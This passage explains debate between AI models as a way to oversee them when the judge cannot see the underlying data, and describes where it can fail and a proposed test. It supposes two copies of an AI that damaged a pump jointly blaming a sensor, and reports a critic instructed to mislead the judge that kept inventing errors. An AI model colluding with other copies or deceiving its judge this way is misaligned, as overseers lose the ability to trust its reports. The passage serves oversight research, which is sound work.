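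In the earlier example, an opponent might cut the judge's acceptance of smooth falsehoods from 99% to 70%. It would also attack true descriptions and might cut their acceptance from 90% to 80%. The falsehoods would then become rarer with each round. But if the opponent's false objections were convincing enough to cut acceptance of true descriptions to 65%, the falsehoods would spread again.

Arnesen and colleagues add that rhetorical tricks are less useful to a debater who faces an opponent. If a confident tone helps debaters equally whether they are right or wrong, both sides can use it and neither gains an advantage. An unsupported claim may also stand out more beside a well-supported one.

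The first step fails when both models make the same error. Some experiments have tested this under an access gap, but only with untrained models. In the image debates, many of Qwen2.5-VL's errors never reached the judge because Molmo-O shared them. Elasky and colleagues list several conditions for debate to help, one of which is that the critic outperforms the judge. Almost any critic with the image can outperform a blind judge, but it may still miss the errors of a model very similar to it.

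The second step fails if both models benefit from the same false account. Two copies of an AI that had damaged a pump might both have a reason outside the debate to blame the sensor, even though the debate itself doesn't reward cooperation, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In the closest test, also from Google DeepMind, researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training mostly overrode the solver's instructions, and its accuracy recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors. The researchers call such instructions a relatively mild test, and their judge could see the whole problem. None of the experiments described here tests two models giving the same false account to a judge who lacks access to data they can see.

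The third step fails when the debaters contradict each other and neither can prove its claim, as in a dispute over the number of minivans. Experimenters have tested this under an access gap, in the debates about images and about fictional continents, but again only with untrained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, but those debaters could prove some claims with verified quotes.

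Training is likely to make such disputes more common, because a blind judge is easiest to mislead in them. The main danger is the judge's consistent biases. Counting eight votes from the same judge, as Google DeepMind did, evens out random mistakes but not a preference for detailed descriptions that affects all eight. A panel of different judges might do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that when similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in mixed panels.

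A direct test would be to train two debaters, using as their reward the verdicts of a judge who has neither the image nor verified extracts from it. The experimenter would keep training them well after their accuracy stops rising, and would sometimes give both the wrong image to see whether either one reports the error.
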